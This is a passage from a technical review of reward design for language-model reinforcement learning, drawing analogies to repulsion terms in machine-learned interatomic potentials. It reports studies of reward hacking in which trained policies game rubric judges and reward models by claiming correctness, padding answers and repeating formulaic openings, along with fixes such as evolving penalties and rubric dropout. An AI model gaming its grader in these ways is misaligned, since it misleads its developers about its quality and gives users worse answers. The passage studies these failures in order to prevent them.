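F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The lead over the policy with no safety training is small, and the comparison included only 70 requests that called for a refusal. A larger automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations shows clearer differences between the policies. Judged by the grader's propositions, 69 per cent of responses were safe without safety training, 96 per cent with the rules and almost 100 per cent with human comparisons. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier,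 ranked the policies in the same order. Training with the rules thus produced slightly less safe responses than training with human comparisons, but far fewer needless refusals.

### A separate list for every prompt

Written rules work well for refusals because a good refusal has a few recognisable parts. Mu and colleagues expected them to be harder to use for tasks like writing a high-quality essay. Since 2025, developers have tried to extend written rules to such open-ended tasks with *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that a judge model checks.

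Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The simplest way to turn the verdicts into a reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that response $y$ meets criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and a response misses only the optional one, it earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. An answer checker is the special case with one criterion and code in place of the judge.

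OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini generated these lists from reference answers, because writing some 40,000 rubrics by hand would have cost too much. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for all prompts, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse, they explain, because generic criteria miss what each prompt requires. Nobody has found a list of criteria that works for every question in the way that one screening curve in the repulsion formula can work for every pair of elements.

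In a smaller experiment, they trained policies on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on other prompts from the same set:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
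| physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Most of a rubric's benefit seems to come from the reference answer, since without it the rubric was hardly better than a simple comparison with the reference. In all three rubric runs, the judge gave a single rating based on the whole list, so it determined how much each criterion mattered. The single rating did better overall than the weighted sum, but it left even more of the reward to a learned function.

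HealthBench probably overstates the benefit of rubric training somewhat, because it also scores responses with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged responses both during training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to write what that judge scores highly would have looked better than it was. The rubric-trained policies also improved, though by less, on multiple-choice science questions, where writing to suit a judge doesn't help.

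### Errors in detection

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the improvement under a rubric is real. They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models apply the same criteria to the same responses. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. During training, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts.

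With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise, though both judges made nearly the same types of error. The most common, about a third of all cases, was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. Judges also credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting two-part criteria would be an easy fix for the most common error.

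A judge's scores depend on its instructions as well as on the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that first learned to imitate responses written to satisfy a rubric and then trained on the rubric reward. The policy increasingly just claimed that its answer was correct and complete. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of its responses for such phrases. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses using the same rubric, but with an instruction not to credit mere claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A policy with a different starting point, which made few such claims, lost only 0.005.

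In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found for learned reward models. On medical questions unlike those in its training, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept climbing to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant difference in strictness would not explain why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

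Yang and colleagues blame the fixed list of criteria. A criterion such as "well-organized" recurs across many prompts and is rewarded the same way at every step. Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy it, such as opening with a tidy bulleted summary, training reinforces that trick wherever the criterion appears. To counter this, they leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. Over the last 200 steps, leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Dropping criteria makes shortcuts less reliable, but each criterion returns in later steps, and the judge still makes the same mistakes when applying it.

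Other repairs include combining several judges in the training reward (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) and looking for defects in the rubrics before training begins (*RubricArmor*, 2026).

### Gaps in the list

Even a perfect judge would not be enough, because the rubric may be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had three reference models compare a medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the model it started from. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

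The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. One such criterion is that the response "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy", according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking that a claim was true. This weighting rewards extra text, much as the judge of Chang and colleagues did, and the trained policies' responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric are still models with their own biases. Even so, a bias against long answers would not by itself explain the loss in factual correctness.

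Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than the ways it can mislead or go off topic. The repulsion formula doesn't have this problem because it penalizes only one thing, atoms getting too close together.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, reverse the usual roles by using a reward model to judge what is good and written rules only to penalise faults. Their method, Dynalize, adds those rules while the policy is training.

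Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It uses the reward model's scores to look for bad habits in responses that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the lower-scoring responses. If the same habit appears in at least two groups, GLM 5.2 writes a penalty for it that a judge can check on a single response. A second pass discards the penalty if an active one already covers the habit, and each round adds at most one penalty. A penalty is removed when no sampled response in a step triggers it.

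A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every training response against the list $\mathcal{B}_t$ that is active at step $t$. The reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. GLM 5.2 works in the background, so training does not have to wait for it.

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the company Sword Health, tested this on two tasks, training for 200 steps on each. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient. The reward model reflects the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the benchmark, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy writes short stories, with a public reward model and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

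| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize ended with a lower reward but better results. The 0.45 difference in counselling late in training slightly overstates the benefit, because a developer watching the benchmark could have stopped the reward-model run at its peak of 3.69. But Dynalize's average late in training is better than that peak too, and the same holds for writing.

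The faults were easy to see on inspection. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread into the reasoning, which the reward model does not score. Among the reasoning texts for stories, the share that named the web forum where the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

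One patient in the counselling data said that irritation had taken over before there was time to pause. The policy trained on the reward model alone opened with "Okay", retold the patient's week and offered three techniques to choose from. The Dynalize policy asked what the irritation had looked like in the moment. On MindEval, the two policies differed most in how natural and unformulaic their replies were, at 3.66 against 2.52.

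### Why the list kept growing

In the counselling run, GLM 5.2 wrote its first penalty at step 5 and its twentieth at step 187. In the creative-writing run it wrote 15, the last at step 180. New faults were still appearing near the end of both runs, so a list written at the start would probably have missed many of them. Dynalize also caught them only after they had spread. For example, "okay" became more common, just as it did without penalties, until a penalty covered it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent a fault that has not yet appeared.

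The list also tended to grow because the most common faults persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed. Some of the added penalties look like rewordings of earlier ones. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining too much of the science behind a technique or symptom. If several of these were active at once, a reply would have received more than one deduction for a single short lecture.

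Rarer faults vanished within a few steps, and their penalties were dropped. In creative writing, however, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and returned at step 45 with a revised description. One case is weak evidence, but there is reason to expect more. Removing a penalty because nothing triggers it is like removing the repulsion formula because no atoms are close together, when the repulsion may be what keeps them apart. Unlike the atoms, a policy has learned to avoid the fault, so it will not return to it at once. But if the reward model still favours the fault, training can bring it back.

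Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They trained a new one on the original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 more, in which a response with a known fault lost to one without it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. A policy trained with the new model still improved and then declined on MindEval, and Dynalize found mostly different penalties this time. One was for curt sign-offs such as "Night.", so training against padding may have pushed the reward too far towards brevity. Active learning on the lithium conductor had a similar weakness, but a single formula fixed it, whereas the retrained reward model needed a new list of penalties.

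A penalty can also be too broad. Baldo and colleagues note that opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a fault only when most replies do it. The judge scores one reply at a time, so it cannot measure how common the habit is and penalises every instance. Another penalty forbids offering a patient two options, which a good counsellor might do. The penalties exclude some good replies, but they were worth having because the reward model had made those habits far too common.

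*EvoRS* (2026) reports the same kind of fix during training, in a system that lets an agent redesign the whole reward. At step 15 of a training run on writing, the agent added a penalty after finding high-scoring responses that contained word-count tags, placeholders and template fragments.

The evidence for Dynalize is promising but limited to two tasks. The counselling conversations are private and the reward model belongs to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat that experiment. Both benchmarks are proxies for quality, and no patients or readers rated the results. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, which could favour policies trained with those penalties. For counselling, two other judges rated the same conversations and their scores showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64, so that result does not depend on one judge. Nobody repeated this check for creative writing.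 Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone. Applying the finished list of penalties from the start of training would have shown how much of the gain came from updating the list.

### The case for keeping a preference model

Baldo and colleagues keep a reward model because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, while human comparisons can reflect qualities that nobody has put into words. They cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model responses, even with a shared rubric. This is a problem for rubrics in counselling, but experts who disagree on rubric ratings may well also disagree about which of two replies is better.

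Gunjal and colleagues instead favor rubrics. Preference models, they argue, need large numbers of comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting, whereas anyone can read a rubric and see what it rewards. Rubrics also helped judges of every size agree with human preferences, with the largest gains for the smallest judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) accepts part of both arguments, saying that reward models that give a single score lead the standard benchmarks but that their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias.

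Neither kind of reward stayed reliable under long optimisation on its own, and no experiment here compares a reward model plus penalties with a good rubric on the same task. The case for combining them is still fairly strong. Rubrics are weakest at listing what can go wrong, and Dynalize looks for failures in the policy's own responses instead of trying to predict them. Mu and colleagues had suggested a similar split for essays, with a written rule to forbid slang and human comparisons to judge whether the essay is coherent.

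## How a fixed term and a learned term are joined

A learned function and a fixed term will give conflicting results for some inputs, and the outcome there depends on how developers joined them. Most methods in materials simulation rely on the repulsion being enormous at short distances. Fixed reward terms, however, are usually small compared with the gains they have to outweigh, so adding one to a learned score may only make a flaw less common.

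### Subtracting the repulsion before training

The simplest way to join the two parts is to add them:

$$E = E_{\text{rep}} + E_{\text{learned}}$$

Developers choose the repulsion first, calculate it for every training structure and subtract it from the DFT energy. They then fit the learned part to the remainder, $E_{\text{DFT}} - E_{\text{rep}}$. If DFT puts a squeezed structure 30 eV above its relaxed state and the formula accounts for 25 eV of that, the learned part has to supply the other 5 eV. A slightly wrong formula does no harm where there are training data, because the learned part makes up the difference.

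Byggmästar, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Nine-element machine-learned interatomic potentials for multiphase refractory alloys*, used this method for nine metals found in heat-resistant alloys, among them titanium and tungsten. For each of the 45 pairs of elements, they fitted a separate screening function to all-electron calculations by Nordlund and colleagues. They kept these functions fixed while they trained two potentials of different design. For most pairs, the repulsion has its full strength below 1.0 Å and fades to zero at 2.2 Å, which is shorter than the usual distance between neighbouring atoms.

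The sum gives the right behaviour only if the learned part stays small where atoms nearly touch. If the repulsion is 410 eV at some distance and the learned part falls to −500 eV there, the atoms attract each other. The holes Darby and colleagues describe are deep enough to cause this. Subtracting the repulsion from the training targets doesn't prevent them on its own, because it changes the targets only for structures in the training set.

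Liu, Byggmästar and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale machine-learning molecular dynamics simulation of primary radiation damage in tungsten*, dealt with this by including structures with short distances between atoms in the training data, such as isolated pairs of atoms and crystals with an extra atom squeezed in. The formula already supplies nearly all the repulsion in these structures, so the learned part is trained to contribute little. They then plotted the learned part alone for a pair of tungsten atoms and found that it was negligible compared with the repulsion at short distances. This check takes little work and is worth copying, because a plot of the total energy can look fine even when the learned part is starting to fall.

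### Adding the repulsion after training

Developers sometimes add repulsion to an already trained potential. *Insights Into Radiation Damage in YBa2Cu3O7-δ From Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Dickson, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2025) compares one such potential with another whose developers subtracted the repulsion before training. The material is a superconductor for the magnets of fusion reactors, where fast neutrons knock atoms out of place.

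Dickson and colleagues pushed single atoms through an otherwise motionless crystal and compared the energies with DFT. The potential with subtracted repulsion matched DFT closely at high energies, with a largest error of around 10 eV. The potential with repulsion added afterwards underestimated the energy by hundreds of electronvolts for barium, yttrium and one of the oxygen sites. They explain that the learned part, which the added term should in principle replace completely at short range, still contributed through terms that involve several atoms at once, and was extrapolating because its training data contained no such close distances.

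The two potentials also differ in their mathematical form, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole gap. Both potentials produced similar average numbers of defects in simulated collisions at 5,000 eV, so the error had little effect there. For higher-energy collisions, Dickson and colleagues recommend the potential with subtracted repulsion. Most reward penalties resemble the repulsion in the other potential, because developers add them to a finished reward model.

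### Switching by distance

Instead of adding the two energies, a program can replace one with the other as atoms approach. DeePMD-kit's *Interpolation or combination with a pairwise potential*, a page in the manual of a program for training learned potentials, gives the energy of atom $i$ as

$$E_i = (1-w_i)\,E_i^{\text{learned}} + w_i\left(E_i^{0} + E_i^{\text{rep}}\right)$$

where $E_i^0$ is a constant for each atom. The weight $w_i$ depends on $\sigma_i$, the approximate distance to the nearest neighbour:

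$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1, & \sigma_i < r_a \\ 1 - u^3(6u^2 - 15u + 10), & r_a \le \sigma_i < r_b \\ 0, & \sigma_i \ge r_b \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{\sigma_i - r_a}{r_b - r_a}$$

The manual's example uses $r_a = 0.8$ Å and $r_b = 1.0$ Å. An atom whose nearest neighbour is 0.9 Å away gets half of its energy from each part, and at 0.85 Å it gets 90 per cent from the repulsion. The polynomial flattens out at both ends of the switch, so the force doesn't jump there.

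The exact distance to the nearest neighbour would cause a different jump, because its slope changes abruptly when another atom becomes the nearest. The program therefore uses a weighted average over all neighbours,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\sum_j r_{ij}\,e^{-r_{ij}/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{-r_{ij}/\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ Å, a neighbour at 1.0 Å counts about 3 million times as much as one at 2.5 Å, so the average practically equals the shorter distance.

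Below $r_a$, the learned energy of the two colliding atoms has no effect, however wrong it is. This is the main advantage over addition. The protection is incomplete, though, because a third atom slightly further away keeps its learned energy, which still depends on the positions of the colliding pair and may be unreliable in such an unfamiliar arrangement. The switch also removes the learned part of each colliding atom's bonds with its other neighbours, although these bonds are weak compared with the repulsion in a hard collision.

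Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced this scheme for aluminium in *Deep learning inter-atomic potential model for accurate irradiation damage simulations* (2019). They tried several switching ranges and chose 1.2 to 2.0 Å. With that range, knocking an atom permanently out of its site took 26.5 eV on average, close to the recommended 25 eV. Two older potentials gave 22.7 and 16.7 eV.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the repulsion does not reduce accuracy for ordinary structures. Most of their figures support this, but the energy added by a misplaced layer of atoms does not. It was 0.070 joules per square metre in the joined potential, compared with 0.132 in the earlier learned potential and 0.142 in DFT. The switch probably did not cause this directly, because neighbouring atoms in aluminium are about 2.9 Å apart, well outside its range. They had also changed the training in other ways. Still,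 developers who add a repulsion and retrain should test ordinary properties again.

### Repulsion with adjustable parameters

Training can also adjust the parameters of the repulsion formula. SchNetPack, another program for learned potentials, does this by default in its *atomistic.ZBLRepulsionEnergy* component, though the user can turn this off. When the parameters are trained, the formula keeps its form but is no longer a fixed term in the sense used here.

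Whether fitting the repulsion's parameters helps depends on the data. Ordinary structures contain little information about collisions, so the parameter values that fit them best may give the wrong repulsion at close range. Byggmästar and colleagues fitted the parameters to accurate calculations on pairs of atoms and then held them constant. Fitting them to ordinary structures would be like using the same comparisons that caused a reward model's error to set the size of the penalty meant to correct it.

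### Data for the joining region

The *joining region* is the range of inputs over which the learned function takes over from the fixed term. For most pairs in the nine-metal alloys, it runs from 1.0 to 2.2 Å. The developers chose to make the repulsion fade there, so it no longer describes the physics by itself, and the learned function needs data to supply the rest. DFT can provide that data for most of the range, since it becomes unreliable only when atoms are closer than about 1.0 to 1.5 Å, depending on the elements.

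Byggmästar and colleagues built these data from 16-atom crystals containing a random mixture of the nine metals. In each crystal, they moved one atom between two of its neighbours while holding the others still. At the tightest point, the energy is a few tens of electronvolts higher than at the start. Energies in this range determine whether an atom struck by radiation leaves its site for good.

They then varied the three atoms through every combination of elements. There are 9 choices for the moving atom and 45 for the pair it passes between, which makes 405 triplets. With one structure for each, the triplets would make up less than 2 per cent of the 22,477 structures in the training set. An ordinary simulation would rarely have produced these arrangements, so building them directly is far more efficient than waiting for them to appear.

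To find remaining errors, Byggmästar and colleagues ran simulations with each of their two learned potentials and selected the structures on which the potentials disagreed most. The true energy, calculated with DFT, usually fell between the two predictions. The potential used to run the simulation typically predicted too low an energy, as expected, because simulations favour structures with low predicted energies.

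Developers of a length penalty could collect similar data by asking annotators to compare responses just above and just below the length at which the penalty starts. The comparisons would show whether readers notice any loss of quality at that length. Without them, a developer may make the reward drop suddenly at a length that means nothing to readers, such as the 1,024 tokens in Zeng and colleagues' formula.

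### What a penalty has to outweigh

Developers usually add a fixed term to a reward with a weight chosen by hand. For example, *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to mix reasoning in words with formal checks in code. The reward gives correctness three times the weight of proper structure, and graded penalties discourage malformed or endlessly repetitive output. Such a reward has the same form as the sum of energies, so the effect of the added term can be calculated in the same way.

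The probability of a configuration includes the factor $\exp(-E/kT)$, where $E$ is its energy, and the best policy includes the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty (written $\tau$ by Cao and Wang). The effect of the fixed term therefore depends on its size relative to $kT$ or $\beta$.

The table compares two lithium atoms 0.15 Å apart at 1200 K with a response that has a flaw such as padding. The reward numbers are illustrative, although Dynalize does deduct 0.5 for each fault.

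| | Close pair of atoms | Flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 410 eV | 0.5 points |
| Scale | $kT$ = 0.10 eV | $\beta$ = 0.1 points |
| Fixed term divided by scale | 4,100 | 5 |
| Effect on probability | divides it by about $10^{1781}$ | divides its relative weight by about 150 |

The repulsion prevents the two atoms from getting this close in any simulation. Even if the learned part were 100 eV too low, 310 eV of repulsion would remain, far more than enough to keep them apart.

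The penalty divides the weight of the flaw by 150, but the reward model may increase it by a larger factor. Suppose the reward model scores flawed responses 0.8 higher than otherwise similar ones. Without a penalty, training multiplies their relative weight by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. The penalty reduces the scoring advantage to 0.3, which still multiplies their relative weight by $e^{3}$, or about 20. If 1 per cent of the starting model's responses had the flaw, the best policy would show it in 97 per cent of responses without the penalty and 17 per cent with it.

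A larger penalty of 1.5 points would work. The flaw would then lower the total reward by 0.7 points, and the best policy would show it in only about one response in 110,000. Mathematically, developers can exclude a flaw as thoroughly as the repulsion excludes overlapping atoms. They have to be cautious because the check also flags some good responses, and a penalty large enough to exclude the flaw would exclude those too.

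A large penalty can also weaken the influence of the rest of the reward. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight responses, four clean ones score 0.8, three clean ones score 0.6, and a flawed one scores −3.5 after a 5-point penalty. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the gap in advantage between the better and worse clean responses is only 0.14. Without the flawed response, the gap would be 2.0. Until the flaw becomes rare, the policy therefore learns mostly to avoid it and little about what makes a clean response better.

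### Training without the KL term

The calculation assumes a KL term, which slows the spread of a flaw that was initially rare. But many current recipes drop this term, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero.

The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. In the long run, a penalty of 0.79 against a flaw worth 0.8 would change nothing, while a penalty of 0.81 would eliminate the flaw. How close a real policy gets to this optimum depends on how long training lasts and which responses it samples. The value of a flaw also varies between prompts, so a penalty just large enough on average will be too small for many of them.

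In standard GRPO, $\beta$ alone does not set the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt but not the KL penalty, so the penalty counts for less when the rewards in a group differ only slightly. The factors of 20 and 3,000 are therefore a guide to how a penalty behaves, but they do not predict a particular training run.

### Letting a check overrule the score

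Developers can avoid choosing a weight by giving the check priority over the learned score. In the table, $r$ is the learned score and $h$ is 1 for a flawed response and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Reward | Outcome for a flawed response with a high learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | $r - wh$ | depends on the weight $w$ |
| Gate | $(1-h)\,r$ | always zero |
| Bands | set by the check, with small adjustments from $r$ | always below every response that passes |
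| Constraint | $r - \lambda h$, with $\lambda$ adjusted during training | penalty grows until the flaw is rare enough |

Mistral's format check is a gate, because a response in the wrong format gets zero reward however good its answer is. A gate cancels the whole learned score, so a policy cannot make up for the flaw by raising that score. But a gate only works if zero is a low score. The reward model of Zeng and colleagues gives scores from −5 to 5, and with a gate on that scale, a response that failed the check would get 0, which is more than a clean response that scores −2.

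Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let an answer checker decide which of two narrow bands a response falls into. A reward model then decides the position within the band. For each prompt, they separate the responses that the checker accepts from those it rejects. They rescale the reward model's scores within each set, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest practically 1. With $s$ as the rescaled score, the reward is

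$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -a + 2a\,s, & \text{answer rejected} \\ 1 - b + 2b\,s, & \text{answer accepted} \end{cases}$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.05, a rejected answer gets a reward between −0.05 and 0.05 and an accepted one between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. The checker sets the large differences, as the repulsion does at short range, and the learned function refines the rest. Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals tended to make training unstable.

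Combining a rule-based checker with a reward model made sense because they made different errors. On 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4 per cent of the correct ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct answers, but only 67.7 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Raising the threshold helped only a little.

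Tao and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematical problems at a time. The table gives the average percentage of test problems solved:

| Training problems | Reward | Tests with easily checked answers | Tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | none | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| easily checked | reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| easily checked | checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
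| easily checked | bands | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| hard to check | reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| hard to check | checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| hard to check | bands | 56.8 | 56.5 |

The bands did best in every comparison, though by less than 3 points when the training answers were hard to check. In that setting, training with the checker alone made the model slightly worse on ordinary tests. With a weaker starting model, the bands beat the better of the two single rewards by 2 to 6 points.

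Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. When every answer to a prompt fails, a checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the reward model still scores some failures higher than others. Using the reward model to rank only the rejected answers raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 per cent on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent on hard-to-check ones.

This benefit carries a risk when all the answers to a prompt fail. Their rewards differ by at most 0.1, but standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these small differences up to a full-sized signal. The reward model alone then determines the update for that prompt. A policy could learn to write failing answers that the reward model scores highly, and the checker would not prevent this because it rejects them all equally.

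The best band width depended on how reliable the checker was. A half-width of 0.05 worked best when the checker could handle the answers, but 0.1 or 0.2 was better for a mixture that included many answers it could not handle. Wang and colleagues similarly chose the switching range for aluminium by trying several values and keeping the best.

### Limiting how often a flaw appears

A constraint sets a limit on how often a flaw may appear instead of a price for each case. Developers maximise the expected learned score on the condition that the flaw appears in no more than a share $\delta$ of responses. A common way to enforce this is to adjust the penalty $\lambda$ after each batch,

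$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar h - \delta)\right)$$

where $\bar h$ is the share of flawed responses in the batch and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the flaw is too common, the penalty rises, and if it is rarer than the limit, the penalty falls.

In the earlier example, the flaw is worth 0.8 points, its starting rate is 1 per cent and $\beta$ is 0.1, so limiting it to 0.1 per cent requires a penalty of about 1.03. If the policy began producing a version of the flaw worth 1.2 points, the penalty would need to be about 1.43. A constraint makes this adjustment automatically, whereas a fixed weight of 1.03 would let the new version become more common.

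Constraints suit habits that are harmless in moderation, such as opening a counselling reply with "Okay". With a limit of 10 per cent, the penalty would disappear once fewer than one reply in ten opened that way. Very low limits are harder to enforce because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true rate. A limit of 0.1 per cent, for example, allows an average of one flawed response in every two batches of 500. Every mistake in the check that counts the flaws also affects the constraint.

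### Fitting a reward model around a fixed term

A developer can also train the reward model with the fixed term already in place, much as Byggmästar and colleagues trained their potentials around the repulsion. Annotators' choices are not numbers, so nothing can be subtracted from them. Instead, the hand-written reward $r_0$ goes into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the learned part $r'$:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r_0(y_a)+r'(y_a)-r_0(y_b)-r'(y_b)]\right)}$$

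Fitting then changes only $r'$, which has to explain whatever the hand-written part leaves unexplained.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used this approach in robotics. One of their hand-written rewards for a robot arm rises as the gripper gets closer to the object and the object gets closer to its goal. A neural network learns a correction from comparisons between short stretches of movement. Across eight simulated tasks, learning was faster with a prior reward and a correction than with a reward learned entirely from comparisons. An automatic teacher that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so its judgements were more accurate than most people's would be.

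In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues started with a reward derived from demonstrations. The robot's success rate stalled at 20 per cent when they retrained that reward directly on comparisons, but reached 100 per cent when they kept it unchanged and added a learned correction. This supports the earlier concern that if a potential is pretrained on simple physics, a second round of training can damage what the first round taught.

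Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step, and rescale the hand-written reward to a standard deviation of 1. The correction can therefore reverse the order of two actions only if their hand-written rewards differ by less than 2. A much larger hand-written penalty would outweigh the correction, whatever people preferred in the comparisons. Within that limit, they want the learned part to override the hand-written one where people disagree with it. The repulsion, by contrast, is meant to override the learned part.

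### Counting a preference twice

If developers fit a reward model first and add a penalty later, both may penalise the same flaw. Suppose annotators slightly dislike padding, and the reward model learns to lower a padded response's score by 0.3. An added penalty of 0.5 brings the total reduction to 0.8. The policy then avoids padding more strongly than the annotators would want, perhaps by leaving out useful detail.

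Learned potentials have a similar problem with dispersion, a weak long-range attraction that standard DFT calculations often miss. The DeePMD-kit manual advises developers to train on DFT energies without the dispersion correction and add the correction during the simulation. It recommends this for efficiency, but doing so also avoids counting the attraction twice, which would happen if the training energies already included the correction.

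Fitting the reward model around the penalty prevents double counting, but it can also cancel a penalty that developers need. The table shows both cases, with illustrative numbers:

| Annotators' view of padding | When developers include the penalty | Learned part | Penalty | Total for padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dislike it (−0.3) | after fitting | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| dislike it (−0.3) | during fitting | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
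| favour it (+0.8) | after fitting | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| favour it (+0.8) | during fitting | +1.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Including the penalty during fitting makes the total reward match the annotators' choices. This is right if their choices reflect what people want. But if annotators favour padding only because long answers look thorough, the learned term grows until it cancels the penalty, so the penalty has no effect.

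Fitting around a fixed term makes sense when the labels are trustworthy but do not cover every input, as is usually the case for interatomic potentials. A model fitted to wrong energies for close pairs would learn to cancel the fixed repulsion, so Byggmästar and colleagues leave out distances at which DFT becomes unreliable. When the labels are biased, developers should add the penalty after fitting and choose its size separately. Baldo and colleagues did this with Dynalize, whose penalties target habits that their reward model overvalues.

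Mu and colleagues found a useful compromise by fitting the weights of their written rules so that the combined reward correctly ranked responses whose order was already known. A rule needed less weight if the reward model already gave lower scores to responses with the fault, and more if it gave them higher scores. This method accounts for both the rules and the reward model, and it prevents the original comparisons from cancelling the rules, but it needs a second set of labels that developers trust more than the first.

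### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some added rewards can never do this kind of damage. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which ones leave the best policy unchanged in every task. The paper studies *reward shaping*, which means giving a learner extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn.

Badly chosen extra rewards can lead a program to learn the wrong behavior. In an experiment Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, because each lap included a stretch toward the goal and riding away carried no penalty.

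Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward is safe if it equals the change in some function $\Phi$ of the learner's state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

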